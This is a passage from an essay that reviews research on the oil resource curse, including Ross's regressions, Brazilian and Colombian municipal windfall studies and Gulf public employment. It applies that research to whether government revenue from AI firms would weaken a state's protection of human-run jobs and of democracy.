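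Ross concluded that oil does more harm to democracy in poor countries, and noted that large discoveries appear to have had no discernible antidemocratic effect in Norway, Britain or the United States. His conclusion holds for a given dollar value of oil exports, which is a larger share of a poor country's economy. But his equation has no term that makes oil less harmful in rich countries or established democracies, so the predicted loss depends only on oil exports as a share of GDP. If they grew to 22.5% of GDP, any country's predicted democracy score would fall by 0.54 points, whatever its initial income. Hardly any rich democracy exported enough oil to test that prediction. In Ross's figures, mostly for 1995, fuel exports were worth 13% of GDP in Norway and only 3% in the Netherlands, the next most reliant Western democracy.

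Ross also found that exports of food and other farm products did not have the same effect as oil, which fits the theory, since farming yields few rents and employs many people. When he accounted for geography by adding a term for the seven states of the Arabian Peninsula, oil's coefficient fell by about 60%, though it remained statistically significant.

His measure of oil has a weakness too. Kuwait and Nigeria score almost the same, at 46% and 45%, although Kuwait has far more oil per citizen. Oil exports are a high share of GDP when a country has a lot of oil, but also when it produces little else. A dictator who ruins the rest of the economy raises the share without exporting more oil, which could make an effect of bad government look like its cause. The five-year gap between the oil figure and the regime score reduces this risk but doesn't remove it.

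### Taxes, patronage, soldiers and jobs

Case studies had suggested several ways oil might hinder democracy. A government with oil money can keep taxes low and spend freely on patronage, so people have less reason to demand a say in government and fewer independent organisations through which to demand it. It can also pay for a larger security force. Oil-based growth may also fail to move people into the specialised industrial and service jobs that, according to modernisation theory, make workers more independent and give them bargaining power over elites.

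Ross tested these explanations by adding a measure of each to his equation. If oil harms democracy by keeping taxes low, for instance, oil's coefficient should shrink once the equation includes taxes.

| Explanation | Measure added | Went with | Change in oil's coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low taxes | Share of revenue from taxes on goods, services, income and profits | More democracy | 17% smaller |
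| Patronage | Government consumption as a share of GDP | Less democracy | 7% smaller |
| Fewer independent groups | Government's share of GDP | Less democracy | None |
| Repression | Military spending as a share of national income | Less democracy (weak evidence) | 6% smaller |
| Repression | Soldiers as a share of the labour force | Less democracy | 7% larger |

Taxes explain more of the association between oil and autocracy than any other factor in the table, but only about a sixth of it. Even if all the reductions in the table could be added together, about 70% of the association would remain. Government consumption includes public salaries, so a state that paid human teachers from AI revenue would raise it. Ross estimates that an extra 5% of GDP in government consumption is associated with a democracy score only 0.15 points lower, which is too small a difference to count against paying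 the teachers.

Ross also found that the tax effect was short-lived. It appeared when he measured taxes one year before the regime score, but it shrank and lost significance with a gap of two or three years. He took this to mean that people respond to a tax rise right away or not at all. This fits poorly with the argument about AI revenue, which assumes that the fiscal bargain weakens gradually over decades as citizens supply less of the money.

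Ross's tax variable measures the share of a government's revenue that comes from certain taxes, but not how heavy those taxes are or what people get in return. A household that pays a fifth of its income in tax and has good schools has less to protest about than one that pays the same and gets nothing, but the variable does not distinguish between their governments. Ross quotes John Waterbury, a Middle East specialist who doubted that taxation had led to demands for democracy in that region at all. Waterbury wrote that predatory taxes had caused revolts there but had not led to pressure for democratisation.

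Ross could test the explanation about jobs on only about 75 countries. Those with more men in industry or services, or more women in industry, tended to be more democratic, while those with more women in services tended to be less democratic. Education, life expectancy and urbanisation made no significant difference. Since oil itself had no significant effect in this smaller group, the test can't show whether oil harms democracy through jobs. Ross suggested that oil money pays for generous schools and clinics while few people hold jobs that give them political bargaining power, which would fit the results.

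### A country's neighbours and its own past

In a footnote, Ross reported that oil was no longer significant when he estimated the equation with fixed effects. This method gives each country its own constant:

Regime of country i in year t = a_i + b × Oil of country i in year t + other terms

The constant a_i accounts for everything about a country that stays the same, such as its geography, its colonial history or a monarchy older than the oil industry, so the estimate of b comes only from changes within each country.

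Suppose an oil exporter scores 1 on a democracy scale in 1990 and a country without oil scores 9. Comparing the two suggests that oil might have lowered the exporter's score by eight points. But if the exporter also scored 1 in 1950, before anyone had found its oil, then oil had not changed its score. Something else explains the gap, so the comparison between countries is misleading.

Comparing a country with its own past can mislead in the other direction. Suppose a third country also scored 1 in 1950, never found oil, and had reached 7 by 1990. Compared with that country, the exporter's unchanged score looks like a loss of six points, because it might otherwise have risen too. Fixed-effects studies can detect such a loss if they also allow for worldwide trends, as Ross's terms for each year do, but the result then depends on how well the countries without oil represent what would have happened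 to the exporters without it.

Fixed effects also discard a lot of information. A country whose exports and regime both stayed about the same between 1971 and 1997 contributes almost nothing to the estimate of b. A non-significant result over those 27 years may mean that oil has no effect, or only that exports and regimes changed too little to detect one.

Haber and Menaldo (2011) used much longer records, going back to 1800, and concluded that there was no resource curse. After controlling for each country's fixed characteristics, they found no negative relationship between oil wealth and changes in democracy. The longer period let them compare many countries before and after oil, which Ross could not do well with his data. But they assumed that a barrel of oil had the same political effect in 1900 as in 1990.

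### What changed in the 1970s

Andersen and Ross (2014) re-examined Haber and Menaldo's data and models in *The big oil change*. Andersen and Ross accepted that the finding of no curse might be right for the period before the 1970s, but they found a pronounced curse from about 1980 onwards. They argue that foreign-owned companies took much of the oil rent until the 1970s, and that oil became an obstacle to democratic transitions only after governments in developing countries captured that rent. On this view, an estimate for the whole period since 1800 combines a few decades of harm with a long period in which oil brought governments far less money.

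Ranjit Lall (2017) reached a similar conclusion by dealing with missing data. Ross's main equation used only 2,183 of 3,752 possible observations, and Ross found in later tests that as the sample shrank, the remaining countries were on average richer, more democratic and more Western. A study that drops every country-year with a gap may therefore lose many of the dictatorships it is about. Lall used multiple imputation, which estimates each missing figure several times from the available data, runs the analysis on every completed dataset and combines the results. He found that Haber and Menaldo's analysis does contain a negative relationship between oil and democracy, but only after governments nationalised their oil industries in the 1970s.

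The studies' agreement is not fully independent, because Lall tested the same data and the same break in time. Oil prices also rose sharply in the 1970s. Governments collected a larger share of the rents as the rents grew, so the date of the break is not enough to tell which change mattered.

The claim had meanwhile become narrower. In 2001 Ross argued that oil makes states less democratic. His later review, *The Politics of the Resource Curse* (2013), found robust evidence that petroleum makes authoritarian regimes more durable, increases some kinds of corruption and, under certain conditions, is associated with violent conflict in low- and middle-income countries. Prolonging a dictatorship is different from undermining a democracy, and Andersen and Ross's result likewise concerns transitions to democracy, not its loss.

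### How far the curse extends

Smith and Waldner doubt that even the narrower claim holds in most places. They grant that most published research supports a political resource curse, but argue that the evidence is weaker than the number of studies suggests. Some studies test whether oil makes a country less democratic, others whether it prolongs dictatorships or makes any kind of regime more stable. Much of the earliest work used measures of oil wealth that have since proved invalid, and very few current studies credibly separate the effect of oil from other causes.

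Smith and Waldner also find that the pattern since the early 1980s varies greatly by region. Oil producers in Latin America became democratic, while those in the Middle East remained firmly autocratic. Most African producers made some progress and then stalled or slipped back, and those in Southeast Asia split between new democracies and entrenched dictatorships. They attribute the differences to political institutions and to the groups each regime relied on, which oil only partly shaped. Iran's shah had oil money, for instance, but the sociologist Theda Skocpol argued that he fell in 1979 partly because he had no alliance with any independent social class.

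Smith and Waldner's strongest claim is that the curse is overwhelmingly confined to the large oil-producing monarchies of the Arabian Peninsula, and that even there the evidence suffers from survivorship bias. Oil may have helped some tiny monarchies become or remain separate states, while similar ones without oil were absorbed by larger neighbours. The data would then include the small monarchies that had oil but not the oil-free ones needed for a fair comparison. When Smith and Waldner corrected for this bias, they found no evidence of a curse.

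This conflicts with Ross's finding that oil's effect survived, at 40% of its original size, when he treated the Arabian Peninsula separately. But that test compared countries with one another, and his result had already disappeared in models with fixed effects. The dispute with Andersen and Ross is harder to settle because the period in which they find pronounced harm, from about 1980, overlaps with the worldwide wave of democratisation, when Smith and Waldner think oil may have helped new democracies last. Both pairs could be right if oil keeps dictators in office and also helps the democracies that replace them survive.

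Revenue that needs no taxation might stabilise whatever regime receives it. Smith and Waldner cite the political scientist Terry Lynn Karl, who argued that Venezuela was a fairly stable democracy for decades because of its oil. Acemoglu and Robinson's account of democracy, which centres on conflict over taxes and transfers, offers an explanation. Oil lets an elected government spend on the poor without taxing the rich, so the rich have less reason to support a coup. It also lets a dictator pay for public services without new taxes, so the public has less reason to revolt.

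### Oil rents and taxes on AI firms

None of these studies measures what a government spends on a protected sector. If a freely elected parliament voted to replace every human teacher with AI tutors, its country could still score 10. The evidence bears on whether citizens keep the means to defend the shield, and on that question it is mildly reassuring for rich democracies. The best-supported harm is to countries that were already dictatorships, and Smith and Waldner point out that the United States and Canada grew rich partly on natural resources and stayed democratic. But such countries depended much less on one industry than the country in the worked example, where AI-run firms produce 60% of output by year 20.

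Taxes on AI firms also differ from oil rents. Under the economist Hazem Beblawi's widely accepted definition of a rentier state, foreigners pay the rents, the money goes directly to the state and only a few people help produce it. A home-grown AI industry would employ few people, but the money would come from private companies within the country. Ross's tax variable includes taxes on company profits, so a government living on AI firms' taxes would score as heavily reliant on taxation. His equation would then predict no loss of democracy from low taxes, even if ordinary citizens paid nothing.

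The stabilising effect of oil might not carry over to AI revenue either. An elected government with oil can help the poor without taking from its richest citizens, but taxes on domestic AI firms fall on those same citizens. They would have more reason to resist the tax, and perhaps elections, than wealthy Venezuelans did. State-owned oil fields have no shareholders who can lobby or move their profits, so the statistics on oil states are a poor guide to how AI firms would use their influence.

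If Andersen and Ross are right about the 1970s, the size of the AI industry would matter less than how much of its profit the government captured. A country whose AI profits go to foreign companies would resemble an oil exporter before nationalisation, so the curse they describe would not apply. A government that owned large stakes in AI firms would be closer to the oil states after 1980. If the country were already democratic, however, their finding about blocked transitions to democracy would not show that its democracy was in danger.

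Ross's suggestion about jobs applies more directly to AI because it does not depend on who owns the industry or who pays the taxes. AI could have a larger effect than oil, since an oil industry employs few people but does not replace teachers or accountants. His evidence on this point is weak, but if he is right, a state could keep paying human teachers for years while parents lost the bargaining power they would need to object if it stopped.

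## Experiments comparing taxes with windfalls

Comparisons between oil states and other countries can mislead because the countries differ in so much besides oil. Two towns in the same country share a constitution, a currency and a court system. Sometimes one receives more public money than the other for reasons unrelated to how well its mayor governs, such as a population cutoff in a funding rule or a change in the world oil price. Economists call this a natural experiment because the extra money is assigned roughly at random. Many towns also collect their own taxes and receive windfalls in the same year, so researchers can check whether a dollar from each source buys the same amount of schooling.

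Town studies can't show whether a democracy would survive if its government lived on windfalls, because mayors have no army and cannot cancel elections, and national auditors and courts can punish them. But the studies show what officials did with the money, which democracy scores don't measure.

Windfalls could weaken a government's service to its people in two ways. Citizens might demand less, because they know little about money they did not pay or care less what happens to it. Officials might steal more or make less effort, even though citizens want as much as before. The argument about AI revenue depends on the second effect. It holds that the government's budget affects its own commitment to protecting human-run sectors, which could happen even if parents still cared about human teachers. A drop in citizens' demands would still matter, because it would remove the votes that keep the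 protection in place when the finance ministry has no interest in it.

### Brazilian towns on either side of a population line

Brazil's constitution sends part of the federal income tax and the industrial products tax to the towns. This fund provides about 40% of revenue in towns with fewer than 50,000 people, while local taxes provide only 6%. Each state has a fixed pool, and each town's share depends on a coefficient set by its population:

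Town's transfer = State pool × Town's coefficient / Sum of all coefficients in the state

If, for illustration, the pool were 100 million reais and the coefficients added up to 50, a town with a coefficient of 0.8 would get 1.6 million and a town with a coefficient of 1.0 would get 2 million. The coefficient rises in steps at set population figures, starting at 10,189. A town with 10,200 residents is due noticeably more than a town with 10,150 in the same state, though the two should otherwise be mostly alike.

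*The Political Resource Curse* (Brollo, Nannicini and colleagues, 2012) compared towns just above and just below seven of these cutoffs. Some towns received more than their population justified, partly because several laws had frozen their coefficients at the old level after they lost residents when part of their territory became a separate town. The researchers therefore calculated what each town should have received from the national statistics agency's population estimates, and used only the part of its actual transfers that this calculation predicted. They also checked that towns did not cluster just above the cutoffs, as they would if mayors could inflate the estimates, and that towns on either side had similar housing and employment in 1980, before the current cutoffs existed.

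They measured corruption using audits from a federal programme that began in 2003. Officials draw towns in a public lottery, and auditors visit them and report every irregularity they find. Auditors found some irregularity in 79% of the 1,202 cases the researchers used, and a serious one, such as fraud or over-invoicing, in 46%.

A 10% increase in transfers raised the chance of a serious irregularity by 7.3 percentage points and the chance of any irregularity by four to five points. The share of audited money tied to serious violations rose by 0.88 percentage points, from an average of about 2%. Most of the audited money came from other federal grants, so the extra transfers seem to have affected how mayors handled public money in general.

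The researchers also looked at 2,877 races in which the mayor stood for re-election. The same 10% increase reduced the share of challengers with a college degree by 2.7 points, from an average of 44%, and raised the mayor's chance of winning by 4 points, from an average of 59%. They found no significant change in the education of the mayors who won.

### Why voters let it happen

Brollo and colleagues explain the pattern with a model in which voters judge a mayor by the services they see. The services a town gets are

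g = θ(τ − r)

where τ is the budget, r is the amount the mayor takes for himself, and θ is his competence. Voters see g and know τ, but cannot see r, so they have to guess how competent he is from the services and from how much they expect him to take.

Suppose voters expect the mayor to steal 10, and he steals 15. With a budget of 100 and a competence of 1, he delivers 85 instead of the 90 voters expected, so they estimate his competence at about 0.94. With a budget of 200, he delivers 185 instead of 190, and they estimate it at about 0.97. Stealing the extra 5 lowers their estimate less than half as much when the budget is 200, so a mayor with a larger budget steals more. The chance to steal also appeals most to people with few good careers outside politics, so the model predicts weaker challengers.

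The audit lottery made it possible to test this because some reports came out before an election and others after it. When a report came out before the election, the mayor of a town with serious corruption one standard deviation above average was about 20 percentage points less likely to be re-elected, against an average of 41%. This penalty was 3.4 points, or about a sixth, smaller in towns that received about 1.3 million reais more in transfers. Much of the penalty came from mayors who did not stand again, perhaps because they or their parties expected to lose.

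The equation has no term for who paid for the budget. Towns on both sides of a cutoff raised very little from their own residents, so the study tests the effect of having more money, not of replacing taxes with windfalls. In the earlier worked example, public revenue grows about twenty-fold in forty years. On this reasoning, officials in that country would have more room to steal even if its citizens had paid all of that revenue, unless the cost of services and voters' expectations grew just as fast.

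Corruption would not necessarily threaten the protection of human-run sectors, either. An official who skims money from the school budget has a reason to keep that budget large. He would stop favoring human teachers only if it were easier to skim from contracts with AI firms.

### Spending that does not reach residents

More money can improve public services even when some of it is misspent. Stephan Litschig studied the same Brazilian transfers in the 1980s and found that towns that received more spent more on public schools and had higher literacy, according to Brollo and colleagues. They consider his result consistent with theirs, because a mayor with a larger budget can build more classrooms while also overpaying contractors.

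Francesco Caselli and Guy Michaels studied Brazilian towns with oil. As Brollo and colleagues summarise the result, oil money raised spending on public goods but did little or nothing for their quality. There was also indirect evidence that officials' pursuit of private gain was the reason. This matters for a protected human sector because a government can report its support as an amount spent. Spending on human teachers could stay level for years while class sizes grew and the money went to a well-connected payroll company.

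The towns Caselli and Michaels studied might have wasted tax revenue just as badly as oil revenue. Without a tax-funded comparison, nobody can tell whether the waste occurred because the money came from oil.

### Property tax against oil royalties in Colombia

Martínez (2016), in *Sources of Revenue and Government Performance*, compared tax revenue with royalties in 969 Colombian municipalities between 2005 and 2011. Colombian municipalities are partly responsible for schools, health care and water, which they fund with local taxes, central government grants and, in some places, royalties on oil and other resources. For the comparison, he needed changes in property tax and in royalties that did not result from how well a municipality was run.

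For property tax, Martínez used revaluations of the properties in the official register on which the tax is based. The law requires a new valuation every five years, but the average urban revaluation came more than eleven years after the last one because a national geography institute carries them out on its own timetable. Of the towns that updated their registers in 2011 and 2012, 80% were on the institute's list at the start of the year. Martínez checked thirty characteristics of the towns, including population, crime and election results, and only the number of parties in council elections changed at the same time as the revaluations. A revaluation raised property tax revenue by about a quarter, or 6,000 pesos per resident.

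For royalties, Martínez used the world price of oil. Companies pay a fixed share of the value of the oil they extract, and the central government passes much of this to the towns where the oil is. Colombia exports less than 1% of the world's oil, so events in one of its towns do not move the price. He multiplied each town's average royalties from 2000 to 2004 by the oil price in each later year. This predicted how much the town would receive if its output stayed the same, which left out the effect of new oil fields or better security.

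He then estimated an equation of this form for each public service:

Service in town i in year t = a_i + d_t + β_T × Property tax + β_R × Royalties

The constant a_i covers everything about a town that stays the same, as in the fixed-effects studies of countries, and d_t covers whatever changed that year across the town's department, a region comparable to a US state. If only the amount of money mattered, β_T and β_R would be equal. If anything, β_R should have been larger than β_T, because the law required towns to spend at least 75% of royalties on education, health and water until they met certain targets, but they could spend most of their property tax as they liked.

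The effect of property tax revenue, β_T, was at least ten times as large as the effect of royalties. An extra 10,000 pesos of property tax per resident, about 2% of an average town's revenue, raised school enrolment by 1.4% and improved an index of water quality by 14%. The same sum in royalties had an effect close to zero. A property revaluation also raised the chance that a town's water was safe to drink by 7.6 percentage points. Neither source of money reduced infant mortality, which depends on much besides town budgets.

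### Other explanations for the Colombian result

Revaluations helped oil towns as much as they helped others, which suggests that oil towns aren't simply worse at spending money. The same local governments achieved more with tax revenue than with royalties. Martínez followed the oil towns for seven years and found no improvement on any measure, even though they had spent more. This makes it less likely that the benefits were only delayed because mayors saved the royalties, which rise and fall with the oil price, or put them into large projects that take years to finish. Royalties from coal did no better.

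Armed conflict is harder to rule out. When oil prices rose, FARC guerrillas became more active in the oil towns, and they could have damaged schools and water systems regardless of what the mayor did. Accounting for this activity barely changed the estimates, but oil prices may also have changed who held office. Dube and Carreri, in *Do Natural Resources Influence Who Comes to Power, and How?*, found that when the price rose, legislators linked to right-wing paramilitary groups won more often in Colombia's oil towns and fewer centrists stood for election. The effect was strongest in areas with more conflict. Part of the failure of royalties could therefore come from armed groups that wanted control of the money, and that part would be a poor guide to a peaceful country that taxes AI firms.

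Martínez's explanation is that voters watch tax money more closely than royalties. He found that higher royalties increased the chance that a national watchdog would prosecute a mayor, find him guilty and remove him from office. Property tax seemed to reduce that chance, though the effect was not statistically significant in the 2016 version. The published article, *Natural Resource Rents, Local Taxes, and Government Performance* (Martinez 2025), reaches the firmer conclusion that higher tax revenue made prosecution of the mayor less likely and higher royalties made it more likely, especially for offences involving public spending.

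Colombian mayors serve one four-year term and cannot stand again, so fear of losing the next election cannot explain why they are careful with tax money. The watchdog, the council and the threat of protest may explain it. Olson's theory does not fit well either. In his theory, rulers improve services because richer subjects pay more tax, but a Colombian mayor who improved the schools would leave office long before a revaluation turned better schools into higher property tax. The Colombian evidence therefore supports the fiscal bargain, in which taxpayers monitor the results. It offers little support for the idea that officials neglect people simply because their prosperity no longer adds to government revenue.

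Royalties resemble taxes on AI firms fairly closely, because companies pay them to a central government that decides who gets the money, and most residents never see a bill. But Martínez's main comparison is between royalties and a property tax, and it leaves out the tax that towns collect from local businesses. If the business tax worked as well as the property tax, the property tax's advantage over royalties would come from towns collecting their own money, and a national government that taxed AI firms itself might do better than the royalty towns. If the business tax worked as badly as royalties, the advantage would come from ordinary residents paying the tax.

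Martínez's results also bear on whether reserving a fixed share of AI tax revenue for human-run schools would protect them. Colombian law reserved royalties in this way, and towns generally complied. Nearly 80% of royalties in 2010 and 2011 went towards the required targets, but Martínez found no measurable gain for residents. However, an auditor can check whether a school employs human teachers by visiting its classrooms, whereas safe water is an outcome that spending may fail to produce. A law that reserves money for teachers' salaries would probably be better at keeping human teachers in classrooms than at making them teach well.

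### When a windfall replaces taxes

In theory, AI revenue endangers human-run work mainly when a government uses it to cut taxes on its citizens' earnings. In 2012, Colombia changed its rules to spread royalties more widely, which took revenue from the producing towns and gave it to others. Álvarez, Castañeda and Hofstetter Gascón (2025), in *Spreading Jam Across the National Toast*, found that towns that lost royalties collected more tax, although not enough to make up the loss. Towns that gained royalties collected less tax, and their total revenue did not change.

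In the towns that gained, the royalties seem to have replaced local tax almost peso for peso. Their budgets stayed about the same, with little extra for new services, but residents paid a smaller share. If Martínez is right, that should have made the money less effective.

*Avoiding a natural resource curse*, which follows 1,078 Colombian municipalities from 2006 to 2017, concludes that resource-producing towns with more efficient administrations made more effort to collect tax. A competent tax office may be enough to stop tax collection from lapsing in some towns.

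*US State Fiscal Policy and Natural Resources* (James, 2013) sets out a model in which even a benevolent government would use a rise in resource revenue to replace some of its other revenue, since its residents would benefit from lower taxes. But the treasury would be left with the same small stake in human-run work whether the tax cut was well meant or careless.

### Do people demand more when they pay?

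Voters might ignore windfalls because they do not know how much money is involved, or because they care less about money that was never theirs. Martínez shows that either could produce his results. If people lack information, a country that relied on AI taxes could publish its accounts, or send every household a statement of what the firms paid and where the money went. These measures would do little if people care less about the money.

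Martínez counted protests to see whether people's demands changed. Higher property tax made a protest about local public services more likely and higher royalties made one less likely, but the difference between the two effects was not statistically significant. Even a clear difference would be hard to interpret, because residents also protest less when they are content. Contentment is an unlikely explanation in Martínez's oil towns, though, because services there had not improved.

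Experiments on individuals avoid part of this difficulty because researchers can randomly assign people who live under the same officials to think about either a tax or a grant. Martínez cites Paler (2013), in Indonesia, and Martin (2014), in Uganda, as experimental evidence that people are more willing to hold a government to account when it taxes them. But showing willingness in an experiment takes little effort. A country's move from taxing wages to taxing AI firms would also take decades, during which people could get used to not paying.

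The protest and experimental evidence also concerns how closely people watch their government in general, and attentive taxpayers could still demand cheaper AI schools.

This evidence does not settle whether people would feel like taxpayers if the government gave them AI revenue as an allowance and taxed part of it back. The Colombian landowners paid their property tax out of money they regarded as their own.

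### Positive and null results together

Martínez and Brollo and colleagues report other town studies, and the results do not all agree.

| Study | Place | Extra tax or other revenue | Extra windfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Martínez | Colombia | Higher enrolment, better water | No better services, more prosecutions |
| Gadenne | Brazil | Better school infrastructure | No effect |
| Brollo and colleagues | Brazil | No test | More corruption, weaker challengers |
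| Caselli and Michaels | Brazil | No test | More spending, little or no better services |
| Litschig | Brazil | No test | More school spending, higher literacy |
| Borge and colleagues | Norway | Larger loss of efficiency | Smaller loss of efficiency |

Lucie Gadenne's study of Brazil is the most similar to Martínez's. Towns that joined a programme to modernise their tax collection improved their school infrastructure, while towns that received larger transfers did not. But towns chose whether to join, and an ambitious mayor might both join the programme and build schools. Martínez thinks the main difficulty in this research is finding changes in tax revenue that do not depend on such choices.

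Studies that tested windfalls alone found mixed effects on schools. Litschig's literacy result shows that transferred money can reach classrooms, which is encouraging for anyone who hopes AI revenue could pay for human teachers. NRGI, a research institute that studies the governance of natural resources, also describes the evidence on the benefits of resource transfers to local government as mixed, and suggests that mismanagement may be the obstacle.

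### From poor towns to rich countries

Most of this evidence comes from places where officials had unusual freedom to misuse money. Brollo and colleagues' working paper, as quoted in José Roberto Afonso's *Windfall of Resources*, calls Brazilian municipalities "a fragile institutional environment". In the oil towns Martínez studied, armed groups competed with the state. Rich democracies have stronger courts, better-funded newspapers and professional civil servants, and voters there can find out how public money is spent without relying on randomly assigned audits.

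Norway, the one rich country in the table, shows the opposite result. Lars-Erik Borge and colleagues found that when municipalities received more money from hydropower, the efficiency of their spending fell, but by less than when their other revenue rose. This fits Brollo and colleagues' model, in which only the size of the budget matters, better than it fits Martínez's account of watchful taxpayers. But in separate research, which Martínez also cites, Borge and Jørn Rattsø found that property taxes made Norwegian public services more efficient, so taxes and windfalls may still have somewhat different effects in a rich country.

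Norwegian towns also work under a national government that still taxes its citizens, and a country funded by AI firms would have no such government above it. In Colombia a watchdog removed corrupt mayors, and in Brazil auditors exposed them, but both worked for central governments. A national government that misused AI revenue would have to be investigated by officials it paid itself. Evidence from poor towns may overstate the harm that windfalls do in countries with strong institutions, but it could understate the harm where the government that receives the windfall also appoints the auditors.

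The amounts also differ. Royalties made up 23% of revenue in the Colombian towns that received them, and Martínez measured the effect of modest changes in that share over seven years. In the worked example, AI firms supply 78% of revenue after thirty years. The town studies don't show whether the harm would grow in proportion to the share, level off once voters had stopped paying attention, or provoke voters into paying attention again.

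These studies also measure failures that officials could hide. Money that voters don't track is easy to waste because residents can't see an inflated invoice and may not know that their water is unsafe. If a government replaced the teachers at the town school with AI tutors, every parent would know right away. Gradual neglect, through unfilled posts and pay that fell behind, would be much closer to what the auditors found in Brazil.

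## Oil-funded states and the citizens they support

The Brazilian and Colombian towns received their windfalls from national governments that still taxed people's earnings. In the oil monarchies of the Gulf, the national government itself depends on a windfall, and it spends much of the money on keeping citizens in jobs that private employers would not offer on the same terms. Saudi Arabia, Kuwait, the United Arab Emirates (UAE), Qatar, Bahrain and Oman all employ many citizens in public offices, while foreigners on temporary visas do most of the work in private firms for much lower pay. These states are the closest existing example of a protected sector funded from outside, with foreign workers in the role that AI might one day fill.

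People in a country that depends on AI tax revenue can keep their income but lose their jobs, or keep both but have no influence over the government that provides them. Oil states have often preserved one of these while giving up another, so it helps to track income, jobs and influence separately.

### Government jobs for citizens

Since the oil boom of 1973, most male citizens in the Gulf have expected to get a secure government job eventually, as Steffen Hertog (2023) explains in *The End of the Old Social Contract in the Gulf*. Governments there also share oil wealth through cheap energy, free schooling and health care, and help with housing, but they share by far the most through public jobs. As a result, ministries employ many more people than they need.

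Kuwait spends more than 31% of its GDP on public pay, the largest share in the Gulf. International Monetary Fund (IMF) staff, who reviewed the economy shortly before this year's war in the Gulf, estimate in *Kuwait 2025 Article IV Consultation* (2026) that about 80% of employed Kuwaitis work for the government, where pay is 40 to 60% higher than in comparable private jobs and hours are shorter. Oil supplied about 92% of public revenue in 2024 by the IMF's broad measure, which includes earnings on invested oil money.

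Saudi Arabia is a less extreme case. Oil brought in about 60% of government revenue in 2024, and public-sector pay took roughly two fifths of spending. In Hertog's figures for 2020, Saudis in government earned an average of 11,668 riyals a month, 45% more than the 8,031 earned by those in private firms, though some of that gap may reflect education and seniority. Public employers provided about two thirds of citizens' jobs in the mid-2010s. That share has since fallen because the government has pushed private firms to hire Saudis, and these firms now employ more than two million of them.

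This spending has not bought good services. Kuwait trails its neighbours in education and in government effectiveness, an index of how people rate public services and the civil service. Its pay system has rewarded length of service over performance, although in January 2026 the Civil Service Council approved changes that link allowances to results.

The comparison with AI is weaker on revenue. Foreigners do Kuwait's private-sector work, but oil pays to protect citizens from that competition, and the government barely taxes domestic private firms. In an AI-run economy, the same firms would both do the work and pay the taxes. Foreign workers also need a wage to live on, which limits how far their pay can fall, whereas the price of AI tutoring could fall much further.

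### Closing the door to the young

In Bahrain, Oman and Saudi Arabia, which have less oil income per person than their neighbours, young citizens have lost the near-guarantee of a state job that their parents had. This happened without any repeal, because governments held down the total wage bill while the working-age population grew, leaving new school leavers with only a small chance of a state job. Those without one compete with low-paid migrants, and in 2022 more than a third of Bahrainis in private jobs earned less than 350 dinars (about $930) a month.

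In *When rentier patronage breaks down*, Hertog (2025) argues that these outsiders now form their own social class, and that their exclusion helps explain unrest in the region since the late 2000s. Labour organisations that represent them have even begun to show solidarity with migrant workers, their direct competitors.

A government could treat human teachers the same way. If careers last 35 years and teachers' ages are evenly spread, a state that stopped hiring would lose half its human teachers in about 17 years without dismissing any. Current teachers would have little reason to strike, and the people who would have become teachers might not know they had lost anything.

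Hertog proposes that Gulf states give up some protected jobs to preserve citizens' incomes. Cutting Bahrain's public payroll by a tenth would free about 140 million dinars a year, or 1,400 dinars for each of the roughly 100,000 Bahrainis in private jobs. He would concentrate the money on the lowest earners. Public employees might resist, but many have children who cannot get a state job.

Governments also decide which citizens to protect. Security forces account for 55% of Bahrain's public wages and recruit almost exclusively from Sunni Muslims, so Shia citizens were the first to be shut out.

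### Why Oman built schools and Equatorial Guinea did not

Oman and Equatorial Guinea each received just over $8,000 per person a year in resource rents between 1995 and 2014. Both were desperately poor around 1970, and each then spent decades under a single autocrat. Between 1971 and 2010, deaths of young children fell from 159 to 9 per thousand births in Oman and from 263 to 109 in Equatorial Guinea. A small circle around Equatorial Guinea's president kept the oil money, and most people there stayed very poor.

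In *From Rents to Welfare*, Eibl and Hertog (2023) try to explain such differences. They accept that a ruler with oil gains little from a healthy and educated population, and may fear one, so by default he keeps the money. They argue that this changes when an organised movement with popular support tries to take over the central government. Schools and clinics can then draw people away from the rebels, and oil lets the ruler pay for these services without cutting his army or taxing his allies. Eibl and Hertog expect no such effect from separatists, because their supporters want to leave the country and are harder to win over with better services.

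Sultan Said bin Taimur of Oman refused to spend. He allocated 75% of his 1968 budget to defence, 1.3% to health and 0.8% to education, and he told British diplomats, "This is why you lost India, you educated the people." By then a rebellion in the southern region of Dhofar had turned Marxist and extended its aims to the whole country, and in 1969 a second group began organising in the north. In July 1970, Said's son Qaboos deposed him with British backing. Pupils increased from 750 in June to 10,000 by the end of the year, and schools from 3 in 1970 to 68 in 1973. Government spending more than doubled in 1971 but was still only 92% of revenue. Qaboos enlarged the army at the same time, and by 1976 he had defeated the rebels.

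British advisers had unusual influence in Oman, so Eibl and Hertog also tested their explanation on countries around the world. They used expert ratings to identify when a country first faced a serious movement against its political system. For each threatened country, they estimated how schooling and health would have developed without the threat, based on the country's earlier record and trends in unthreatened countries. In oil-rich states that faced a bid for central power, secondary school enrolment over the next 15 years was 15 percentage points higher than the estimate, and access to health care and education became more equal. Separatist threats brought no consistent improvement, and neither did threats of either kind in countries without much oil.

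These findings held when Eibl and Hertog left out the Middle East. Results for primary schooling were mixed, though, and the effect appeared only for left-wing movements, which tend to demand redistribution. Rebellions are also not random. Bad services may provoke them, although Eibl and Hertog argue that this should make later improvement harder to detect. They could not test whether oil-rich rulers who face no threat provide less than rulers without oil, so the half of their account that fits Equatorial Guinea remains untested.

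The two countries had similar revenue and opposite outcomes, which counts against the idea that a government's budget interest determines how it treats its people. Oman's experience after the war matters even more for the shield. Acemoglu and Robinson's commitment problem implies that transfers would stop once the poor were no longer dangerous. Oman's left had virtually disappeared by the late 1970s, yet the government has kept providing generous services ever since. Eibl and Hertog point out that withdrawing them would give opponents something to rally around.

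Omanis got services and, for a generation, state jobs, but little influence. Repression also increased in all the groups of countries that Eibl and Hertog studied. They consider repression risky for a ruler because soldiers may change sides. AI systems in the army and police might reduce that risk.

### Citizens with no stake in private business

Kuwait gave its citizens more influence than any other Gulf monarchy, through the region's most powerful elected parliament. In *The Wages of Oil*, Herb (2015) asks why Kuwait did so little to build an economy beyond oil, while the UAE, which had no comparable parliament, built Dubai into a global business centre.

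He argues that most citizens gain little from private business. They work for the state, and private firms hire foreigners and pay almost no tax, so private-sector growth brings them neither jobs nor money for state salaries. It does bring crowded roads, more expensive land and more foreigners. Citizens who own land or companies do gain. In Kuwait, members of parliament answered to the majority on state salaries, so they pressed for higher pay and obstructed projects that they thought would enrich a few business families. The UAE's rulers could ignore such complaints, and citizens there now make up only about a tenth of the population.

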